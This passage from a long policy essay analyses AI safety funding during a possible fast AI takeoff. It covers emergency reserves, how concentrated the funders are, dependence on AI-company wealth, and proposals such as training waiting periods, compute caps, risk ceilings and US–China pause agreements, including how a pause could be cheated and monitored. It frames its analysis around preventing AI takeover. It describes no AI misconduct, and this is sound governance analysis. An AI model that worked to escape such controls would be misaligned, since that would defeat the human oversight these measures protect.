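MacAskill also worries about his own argument because learning to give well on a large scale may require trying things in the world one after another, which no amount of AI thinking can speed up. Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter on *Contra MacAskill*, rejects the whole plan because he expects that by then people will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of money. Another commenter traces the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so a donor who gives late could still do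 a great deal. That argument is weaker for a reserve meant only to prevent AI takeover.

### Compute, pay and public communication

A reserve could also buy things that don't depend on AI replacing researchers. The obstacles and arrangements below are inferences about a takeoff lasting months.

| Purchase | Main obstacle | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | Labs want the same chips | Contracts that guarantee capacity |
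| AI labour | Labs withhold their best models | Access agreements and secure facilities |
| Emergency pay | Too few managers, and rival offers from labs | Named candidates and agreed leave |
| Public communication | Audiences don't trust a new voice | Established spokespeople and tested material |

Safety researchers outside the labs seldom seem to feel short of compute, but some inside the labs say they get great value from having a lot of it. Outsiders may not have planned for large amounts. Coefficient Giving already encourages grantees to ask for bigger compute budgets, which gives them a chance to find out what they would do with more.

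High pay could bring in experienced people without waiting for a training programme. One proposal for spending very large sums includes hiring about 200 fairly junior people, a number limited by management capacity, at $10 million a year each. That would use $1.5 billion in nine months. The pay needed would rise with the value of AI companies, because potential recruits own shares in them or could work there. Someone hired away from a lab would also lose access to its models, so paying for a temporary move to a government institute or an evaluator with good access may achieve more.

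A funder can buy advertising within days, but building a reputation takes longer. A funder who wants to change who governs also has to wait for an election. Manifund suggests helping to put wise leaders in charge of the US government before the intelligence explosion, and expects even more spending on the 2028 election than the $20 billion it cites for 2026. A takeoff from January to September 2027 would include no presidential or midterm election, so a funder would have to spend any campaign money beforehand.

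### Making a reserve usable

A funder is more likely to act in time if it decides in advance what would make it release the money. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence but let METR share its highest-level conclusions, so the trigger can be an evaluator's conclusion even if the funder never sees the data. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, so a rule that releases money "when progress doubles" would lead to disputes over which analysis to use. The rule should name the measure, the evaluator, the person who decides close cases and that person's deadline.

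Several signals can work better than one. Suppose a funder watches three independent signals, each with a 60% chance of detecting a takeoff in time and a 20% chance of a false alarm in a year without a takeoff.

| Release rule | Detects a takeoff in time | False alarm in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | 94% | 49% |
| At least two signals | 65% | 10% |

The funder could release a small part of the reserve on the first signal, for purchases that would be useful anyway, and the rest on the second. Real signals are not fully independent, because an evaluator's assessment and a lab's risk report both rely on what the lab discloses. A lab that stopped cooperating could cut off both, so an evaluator losing access should perhaps count as a signal too.

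Vetting can also happen early. A funder could ask each organization it trusts for two budgets, one for doubling in size within a month and one for using ten times the money, then complete the legal work and approve the grants subject to the trigger. It would need to review the approved grants perhaps twice a year, which would take some of the staff time that Muehlhauser says is scarce. In Resolution's grant, $52 million depends on hiring and compute needs, which shows that grantees will accept conditional money. Small trials of automated safety research would show which budgets are realistic.

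The funder may also change its mind. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the risk that donors' values drift while they save, and suggest handing control irrevocably to independent foundations bound by a constitution. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) likewise argues that wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. An irrevocable transfer would protect a reserve from a donor who hesitates or finds another use for the money, but a badly written constitution could stop the foundation from responding to a takeoff its founders didn't foresee.

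All of this preparation costs money now. MacAskill accepts that spending which helps a donor give more effectively at the crucial time will often look like the best option. In the earlier illustration, a funder with 100 units gets the equivalent of 100 by spending them at once, or 54 by holding them without preparing. If it spends 10 units on preparations that raise the deployable share from 0.3 to 0.7, holding the remaining 90 is worth about 113. Such preparations would be better than spending everything at once as long as they cost less than about 20 units.

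## Funder concentration and bets that fail together

Preparation makes a funder's reserve more useful, but it doesn't protect the field if every funder has prepared for the same takeoff scenario. Funding is concentrated when a few funders hold most of the money, and bets are correlated when they would fail in the same scenario. This correlation usually happens because the funders share a belief, a source of wealth or a way of choosing grants.

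Two hypothetical fields have 100 units of money each. In the first, ten funders have 10 units each, and all are sure that takeoff will be slow. In the second, two funders have 50 units each, and one is sure that takeoff will be slow, the other that it will be fast. As in earlier examples, the true chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, and the good done in each scenario grows with the square root of the money spent on it.

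| | Ten funders, one belief | Two funders who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share | 10% | 50% |
| Good done in a fast takeoff | 0 | 7.1 |
| Good done in a slow takeoff | 10 | 7.1 |
| Expected good | 7.00 | 7.07 |

The field with two funders is much more concentrated but hedges better, because it achieves something in either takeoff scenario. Its expected good is only slightly higher, and would be lower if returns were constant.

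### How concentrated is the money?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. The figures below come from its 1 November edition, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 13% |
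| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled European fund | Not given | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint funding rounds | 0 | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 3% |
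| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of each funder's squared share. It equals 1 if one funder gives everything and 0.1 if ten funders give equal amounts. For this list it falls from 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which rises from 1.8 to 3. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54% even though it more than doubles its giving.

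Many of the 2026 figures are guesses. The summer edition of the bulletin implied a 56% share for Coefficient Giving and an index of 0.38, mainly because it included an expected $350 million or so from Longview. The current Longview figure, $200 million, comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had published no list of them by November. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the index 0.42.

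Some money also appears twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants. A larger problem is that each row is an organization, and one donor can fund several of them. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first. Counting all of this as one donor's money raises the largest share to about 56% and the index to 0.35. The list leaves out AI companies' own safety teams and most government spending, so these figures describe only philanthropy.

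### Why separate funders can make the same mistake

Few people have studied takeoff speed, so funders probably rely on many of the same forecasts. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly neglecting fast takeoff. Two funders who decide independently will both neglect it 9% of the time, but ten funders who follow the same forecast will all neglect it 30% of the time. Even if there is only a 50% chance that the ten follow the same forecast, and they otherwise decide independently, all ten will neglect fast takeoff about 15% of the time.

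Funders share people as well as forecasts. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits with Cotra on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. The programme's former head moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, another funder on the list, evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. These ties help funders learn which groups do good work. But an applicant who fails to convince one of these people may have fewer independent chances elsewhere than the list suggests.

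Projects that prepare for different takeoffs can fail together if they depend on the same funder. Todd noted in early 2025 that many safety organizations received about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. If it withdrew, such an organization's other donors would have to give five times as much to fill the gap. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can have experiences, and groups linked to the rationalist community, an online network that has long worried about AI. Each decision may have been right, but it affected a whole category of organizations at once.

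A separate grantmaker can still depend on a larger funder, as BlueDot Impact does. It received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and in September 2026 it took over Coefficient Giving's programme of grants for people changing careers. Applicants now deal with BlueDot, but part of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

### Should safety funders own AI shares?

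Much of the field's money also depends on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, although the Associated Press reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, are still heavily exposed to AI. The Next Web points out that gifts from founders, employees and corporate budgets all come from the same few companies.

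One advantage of this exposure is that AI shares will probably rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when the field would need money soonest. Investing in assets that gain value as a problem gets worse is sometimes called mission hedging.

Suppose AI shares triple if a fast takeoff is coming and lose 40% if a slow one is. With 30% credence in a fast takeoff, their expected return is 32%. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose an ordinary investment fund earns 32% in either case. If a dollar does twice as much good in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, AI shares do 29% more expected good than the ordinary fund. If a dollar does only half as much good in a fast takeoff, because there is so little time to spend it, AI shares do 22% less. Mission hedging therefore works only if the funder can sell the shares at a higher price while money can still buy something useful.

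The advantage also shrinks when everyone owns the same shares. If all the field's money were in AI companies, the field would be five times as rich in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. With square-root returns, an extra dollar that would otherwise be worth twice as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one would be worth only about 0.9 times as much, so the ordinary fund would be slightly better. On these figures, a small funder whose peers are all heavily invested in AI should own few AI shares or none.

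A crash is the obvious danger. One of Chen's commenters suggested that losing the money might be tolerable, since safety funding would be worth much less if AI stalled, but if a crash led to a slow takeoff, there would be many years of useful work left and little money to pay for it. Chen notes that the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another system, in which case takeoff could continue without the field's money. Selling AI shares and buying others might not help much. Another commenter reported that Anthropic employees think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy.

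A funder with a large stake in an AI company also has a conflict of interest, because it loses money if its grantees win rules that slow the company down. Officials and the public then have a reason to doubt the grantees' advice, whether or not the stake affects any decision.

### What Anthropic's wealth could change

The money expected from Anthropic could make AI safety funding much larger and more correlated. Canelakes describes several sources of this money, using share counts and estimates by the news site TechCrunch. The table below values each at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November 2026.

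| Source | Approximate value | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for payments |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21 billion | Most can't be sold or given until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $49 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $118 billion | Not binding, and sale restrictions may last until November 2027 |

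Most of this money may go to other causes. If safety received 5% of the $144 billion in the first three rows, it would get about $7 billion, nearly four times the total that Manifund expects from all listed funders in 2026. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives helping workers affected by AI as an example of what its fund might do. It also rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations, so campaigns for new laws would need other donors.

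The value of the founders' pledges has moved with the company's. In early 2026, 80% of their holdings was worth about $38 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gave roughly twice that figure in October, and at the offering price in November it was $112 billion. The pledges had tripled in value within nine months, though no founder had promised a larger share. The Public Benefit Fund is tied even more strongly to the share price, because the board may give it another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the first increase could come at $124.50 a share.

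Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels expected for the new AI wealth. If most of the money goes through them, thousands of new donors might add few new opinions about what to fund. Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, doesn't expect the organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" and says there is a lot of room for others.

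Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns of groupthink. Many nonprofits that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share its staff's worldview, and billions of dollars in donations would make that worldview even more prominent. Some people in the field fear that one company's theory of change (its account of how its work will make AI go well) could become the whole field's. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects evaluators, alignment researchers and groups that design practical rules for companies to gain most from the donations. It expects little to go to PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both want to halt the development of more powerful AI. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down.

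That approach could work in a fast takeoff if a careful company is ahead and can make its systems safe in the time it has. If safety takes longer than any company will wait, most donations will have funded work that could not succeed, while groups able to campaign for a slower takeoff will have had little money. The field's bets would then fail together even if it had thousands of donors.

Some grantees try to protect their independence. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and has turned down other donations. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. When Transformer asked, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. A strict policy makes an evaluator more credible but leaves it fewer funders, so an evaluator that refuses Anthropic money may depend more on Coefficient Giving.

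The worry may be exaggerated. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, about half of whom take part in its donation programme. These donors may disagree with their employer, or give to global health. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, would be very enthusiastic about employees spending money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than most donors do. The result will depend a good deal on whether they choose for themselves or all consult the same few advisers.

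### How well do the remedies work?

Several funders already offer alternatives to a single large grantmaker. Most bring in new people to choose grants, but only some bring in a new source of money.

| Remedy | Size | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF's S-process | $64 million in 2026 | Twelve part-time evaluators advise the donors | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million in its first round | Fifteen part-time evaluators advise the donors | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors |
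| Manifund's regranting and public projects | About $8 million in 2026 | Individual regrantors and donors | Many donors |
| The Alignment Project | More than £27 million in total | UK AISI | The British government, companies and foundations |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million in 2026 | Its own staff | More than a dozen donors |

In the S-process, each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Software combines these estimates into recommended grants, favouring applicants that at least one evaluator rates very highly over those that everyone finds acceptable. Unusual projects can therefore be funded without broad agreement, which makes the process a good way to reduce the risk that grants fail together because they rest on the same beliefs. It does much less to reduce the risk of relying on the same donors' wealth, since two donors fund the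 whole main round.

Giving many people a say also caused problems in the 2026 round. Its organizers expected one of its three tracks to distribute $2–4 million, but it distributed $31 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some recommended applications did not go ahead. The company has since formed a panel of outside organizations to comment on disputed grants, but the panel can't approve or veto them.

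Lightcone Commons is a faster version of the same idea. Its evaluators include Mowshowitz, Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Several are prominent in the rationalist community, whose groups Good Ventures stopped funding, so their choices will probably differ from Coefficient Giving's, though perhaps less from one another's. The first round allowed about two months between the deadline and the recommendations, which is a long time in a nine-month takeoff. The platform's founder hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks in early 2027. The platform also lets selected people make immediate grants and recover the money from the next round.

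Regranting gives individuals a budget they can spend without a committee's approval. Manifund can complete a grant within days. SFF has a similar scheme in which about 40 people each control $400,000–500,000. Regranting is probably the best way to get many independent judgements quickly, but SFF's scheme and Manifund's yearly total together come to only about $28 million, or 1.5% of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026.

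Government money doesn't depend directly on one company's share price, but it often comes with narrow conditions. For example, AI Forge, a US programme run by two federal research agencies, offers university-led teams about $1.5 million for a year's work. The Alignment Project can support a wider range of researchers, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so it still depends partly on AI wealth. Berger told Semafor that government won't move as fast as philanthropy on AI safeguards. These programmes therefore seem more useful for a slow takeoff, or for building expertise before a fast one.

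Astralis does more to diversify funding sources. No single donor dominates it, and it accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Its donors could still lose money in a general crash, but a fall in Anthropic's shares alone would hurt it less. It also focuses on work in Europe and Asia, which US funders may overlook.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety or biosecurity. Under its October 2026 conflict-of-interest policy, it will now normally give any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation at once, so that neither it nor Good Ventures has a financial interest in the companies. The foundation will use the proceeds to buy bed nets, according to its *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

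The policy makes Coefficient Giving's advice on AI rules more credible, but it doesn't remove the field's dependence on AI wealth. It covers only shares from Coefficient Giving's own investments, which might total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, not its donors' fortunes. It also gives up mission hedging on those shares. If the companies became very valuable just before a takeoff, the gains would go to fighting malaria, not to safety.

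### The case for one large funder

A large funder can employ specialists and make commitments that smaller ones can't. By Manifund's estimate, Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, compared with about 65 at all the other listed funders combined. Its $160 million commitment to Resolution was larger than any other listed funder's expected 2026 budget, except those of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Smaller funders could have shared the cost, but only after agreeing on the plan.

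A single funder can also notice gaps across the field. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to start organizations to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Independent funders might leave such problems alone because each assumes that another will take them on. But as a funder grows, it can become too bureaucratic to change direction or less willing to back neglected and sometimes strange ideas. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organization wants to avoid both as it grows.

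A single funder can also hedge deliberately. With the ideal split calculated earlier, one funder with all 100 units would do 7.62 units of expected good, more than either group of funders at the start of this section. Even if its credence were wrong, it would do better than the two funders who disagree as long as that credence was between about 2% and 50%. Outside that range it would do worse. At 70% credence, for example, it would do only 5.5 units of expected good.

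A small amount of independent money can correct much of the damage. Suppose a large funder spends 90 units of money on slow takeoff and an independent one spends 10 on fast takeoff. Together they do 7.59 units of expected good, almost as much as the ideal division. If they swap scenarios, the total is about 5.1, compared with 3.0 if all the money goes to fast takeoff. The field can therefore keep most of the advantages of a large funder if perhaps a tenth of its money comes from people who notice and fund what that funder neglects. SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together supply about 6% of the 2026 total, but some of that is Moskovitz's money too.

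## Policy proposals for sudden and for gradual takeoff

A wider range of funders could pay for more advocates but could not add days to a legislative session. Legislatures pass few AI laws in any year, and officials who hear a new demand every week stop listening. Advocates therefore have limited political influence, and each policy ask (a specific measure they request from a government or company) uses up some of it.

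Policy proposals also affect one another more than grants do. A disclosure law can provide the data needed to set a later limit on training, while legislators who pass a weak law can come to believe they have dealt with AI. No proposal does much good until it takes effect. Suppose a measure takes a year to pass and another year to staff. If advocates began in January 2027, it would come too late for a 9- or 18-month takeoff that started the same month, but it would cover the last eight years of a ten-year one.

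### Powers that must exist before a sudden takeoff

In a takeoff lasting months, officials can use powers they already have but can hardly create new ones. The clearest example is the authority to halt a training run. If officials without it learned in the third month that a lab's models were improving dangerously fast, they would have to persuade the company to stop or get a new law passed within weeks.

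Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under this law, testers from the government or licensed private firms could block training inside a company as well as releases to the public, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Control over releases alone would be a weak safeguard, because a sudden takeoff could happen inside a lab before it released anything.

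Evaluators inside labs also need access agreements before takeoff begins. METR already has one with Anthropic, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

The same essay welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Advocates can now ask for what would make it useful in an emergency, such as staff on both sides who know each other and an agreed list of what to report.

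Verifying chips probably takes longest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It treats verification as essential because the parties don't trust each other. Inspectors must know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing, and nobody could compile a worldwide register of chips during a nine-month takeoff.

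### Measures that improve with practice

Disclosure rules, audits, liability and technical standards work better after a few years. Auditors learn which records reveal a problem, and officials learn which definitions companies can evade. Liability develops even more slowly, since courts decide one case at a time. Amodei wants to keep ordinary liability alongside new rules, so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for harm just by complying with an AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. No court would reach a verdict during a nine-month takeoff. The prospect of paying damages might still make companies more careful beforehand, though it is a weak deterrent against a disaster after which no lawsuit would be possible.

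Some measures, such as evaluators inside labs, suit both sudden and gradual takeoff. Audited compute reports might too. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on such checks, even a limit that never mentions compute, because a company could break it on chips that nobody monitors. Frequent reports might also reveal a lab moving chips from customers to research as a takeoff began, though annual reports would be too slow for that.

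### How quickly would current laws act?

Three US states have passed laws for the largest AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares these laws and Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait with three takeoffs that begin in January 2027.

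| Measure | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: report within 72 hours | 1% of the takeoff passes first | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| California: report within 15 days | 5% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Illinois: annual audits from 2028 | No audits | One at most | About nine |
| Amodei: one wait of 60–90 days | 22–33% | 11–16% | About 2% |

Both reporting deadlines are short enough for a nine-month takeoff, but they start only when an incident occurs. Faster research doesn't count as an incident, so a takeoff could go on for months without triggering a report. The officials who receive a report also need a way to respond. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold.

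The Illinois audits would miss a nine-month takeoff in 2027. If such a takeoff began in 2029, auditors might visit once, possibly before the takeoff started. In a ten-year takeoff, they would have time to compare companies and tell legislators what was missing from the law.

Once it became law, Amodei's proposed waiting period would act sooner than the other proposals because it would apply automatically to each new model, without an official first having to recognize that a takeoff had begun. But a takeoff starting in January 2027 would probably be well under way before Congress could pass the law.

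### Building capacity before the uncertainty resolves

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know which rules they will need. They make five assumptions:

1. Transformative AI could plausibly arrive within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
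4. It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
5. Governments take a long time to build the capacity to govern well.

Because the third assumption is a reason not to impose strict rules today and the fifth is a reason not to wait for certainty, Winter and Bullock recommend measures that give governments information and skill without restricting companies much. These include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels between allied governments, and testing before release. Agencies could also update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

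People who disagree about AI's dangers can support this programme, which makes it politically easier to adopt. Winter and Bullock count its cost mainly in taxpayers' money, and conclude that almost anything that improves the odds is worth paying for. But every measure also needs a sponsor and time on the legislative calendar, so advocates still have to decide what to ask for first. Information alone also achieves less in a sudden takeoff, when a well-informed agency with no power to give orders can only advise. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible authority, but that is the part of the programme most likely to provoke opposition.

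*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026 by the US research organization RAND, argues for investments that are useful across scenarios and sets explicit triggers for changing course. The triggers include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself and the automation of more than half of AI research. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, so RAND recommends tracking several indicators in real time. A legislature could attach powers to such triggers in advance. For example, it could authorize evaluators to delay training once auditors confirm that AI is doing most of a lab's research.

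### How much time would a wait or a cap buy?

Amodei proposes slowing recursive self-improvement by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Research would continue with the previous model during each wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would delay it by 37 days if it applied throughout. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slowing down and claimed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock quote this claim, but on their figures the 60-day rule would provide about a third of a year.

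Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei has said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

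annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a version that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems in more capable models take longer to find. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, which would start the clock. Until the wait ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing, though it could continue training it. Blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

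In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose rules that would move compute from capability research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect this to prevent AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

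The AI Futures Project has also suggested letting labs do research only with models at least nine months old. In a nine-month takeoff, this rule would limit labs to models from before the takeoff began, which would cut off most of the feedback from better models to faster research. In a ten-year takeoff, it would slow labs only modestly.

### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

A government that slows its own companies will want to limit the danger without losing the lead to a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies whether a government can promise both. A risk ceiling caps the chance of catastrophe each month, at close to 1% in Gan's example. A deadline limits how late any milestone may arrive. Gan sets this limit at 12 months, about as long as a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

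An 18-month takeoff could then last up to 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If all the lab's compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months in Gan's central case, or about 17 months in total. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30). Nobody has measured its productivity in these terms.

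Under one policy, a lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research that would otherwise have taken half, and it can use the rest for safety. The safety research productivity this policy requires is within 21% of the minimum that any policy needs. At the required productivity, the policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

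The same arithmetic is much less favorable for a sudden takeoff. Suppose a full-speed takeoff lasts nine months and still carries a 75% risk. The monthly danger is then twice as high, so researchers must halve it one more time, and the same deadline gives them only 21 months. Safety research would have to be at least 96% as productive as Gan assumes. For a ten-year takeoff, 7% would be enough to pass this minimum test. A ceiling with a firm deadline therefore mainly suits a gradual takeoff. A law meant for a sudden one should state whether the ceiling or the deadline takes priority if the government can't keep both.

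### Plan A and agreements that weaken over time

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes much more than a domestic limit. According to the summary in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the plan to an arms control deal that leaves room for research on aligning and controlling AI.

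An agreement in 2029 would come too late for a 9- or 18-month takeoff that began in January 2027. The AI Futures Project recognizes that governments may need to act domestically first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that domestic limits would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) goes further and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and expects careful choices to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China.

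Plan A could also turn a gradual takeoff into a sudden one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the deal holds back software from about 2030 while compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The extra compute could help safety researchers, but if the deal collapsed, companies could use it to improve AI very quickly. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months would take about three months after the first hundredfold increase and less than two weeks after the second. Experiments that take a fixed amount of time would make the takeoff longer than these estimates, but the trend toward a faster takeoff is still worrying.

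Gan finds a related weakness in any agreement to pause. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this help fades as the gap closes. If it broke the agreement in month 24 of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

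The other country therefore has less time to respond and needs more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Conditions in Gan's example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Central case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

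Plan A's pause lasts about 60 months, so it would need better terms than any of these. Cheaper monitoring is one option, and limiting the growth of compute would address the problem directly. Both are reasons to start work on verification long before anyone signs an agreement.

Gan also finds that some domestic rules can raise the world's risk while lowering the leader's own. If the follower continues to race, a monthly risk ceiling or a rule requiring older models for research slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about China, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute and can use it to run AI researchers. Gan's model supports part of this argument,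 since a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Export controls therefore affect how cautious a government can be at home.

### Who benefits from emergency powers?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He has also described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise raises the possibility that the companies want rules that block new competitors.

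Anthropic has since slowed down a little without permission. Besides adopting the 14-day wait, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. A law that slows every frontier company removes most of that disadvantage, at least within one country.

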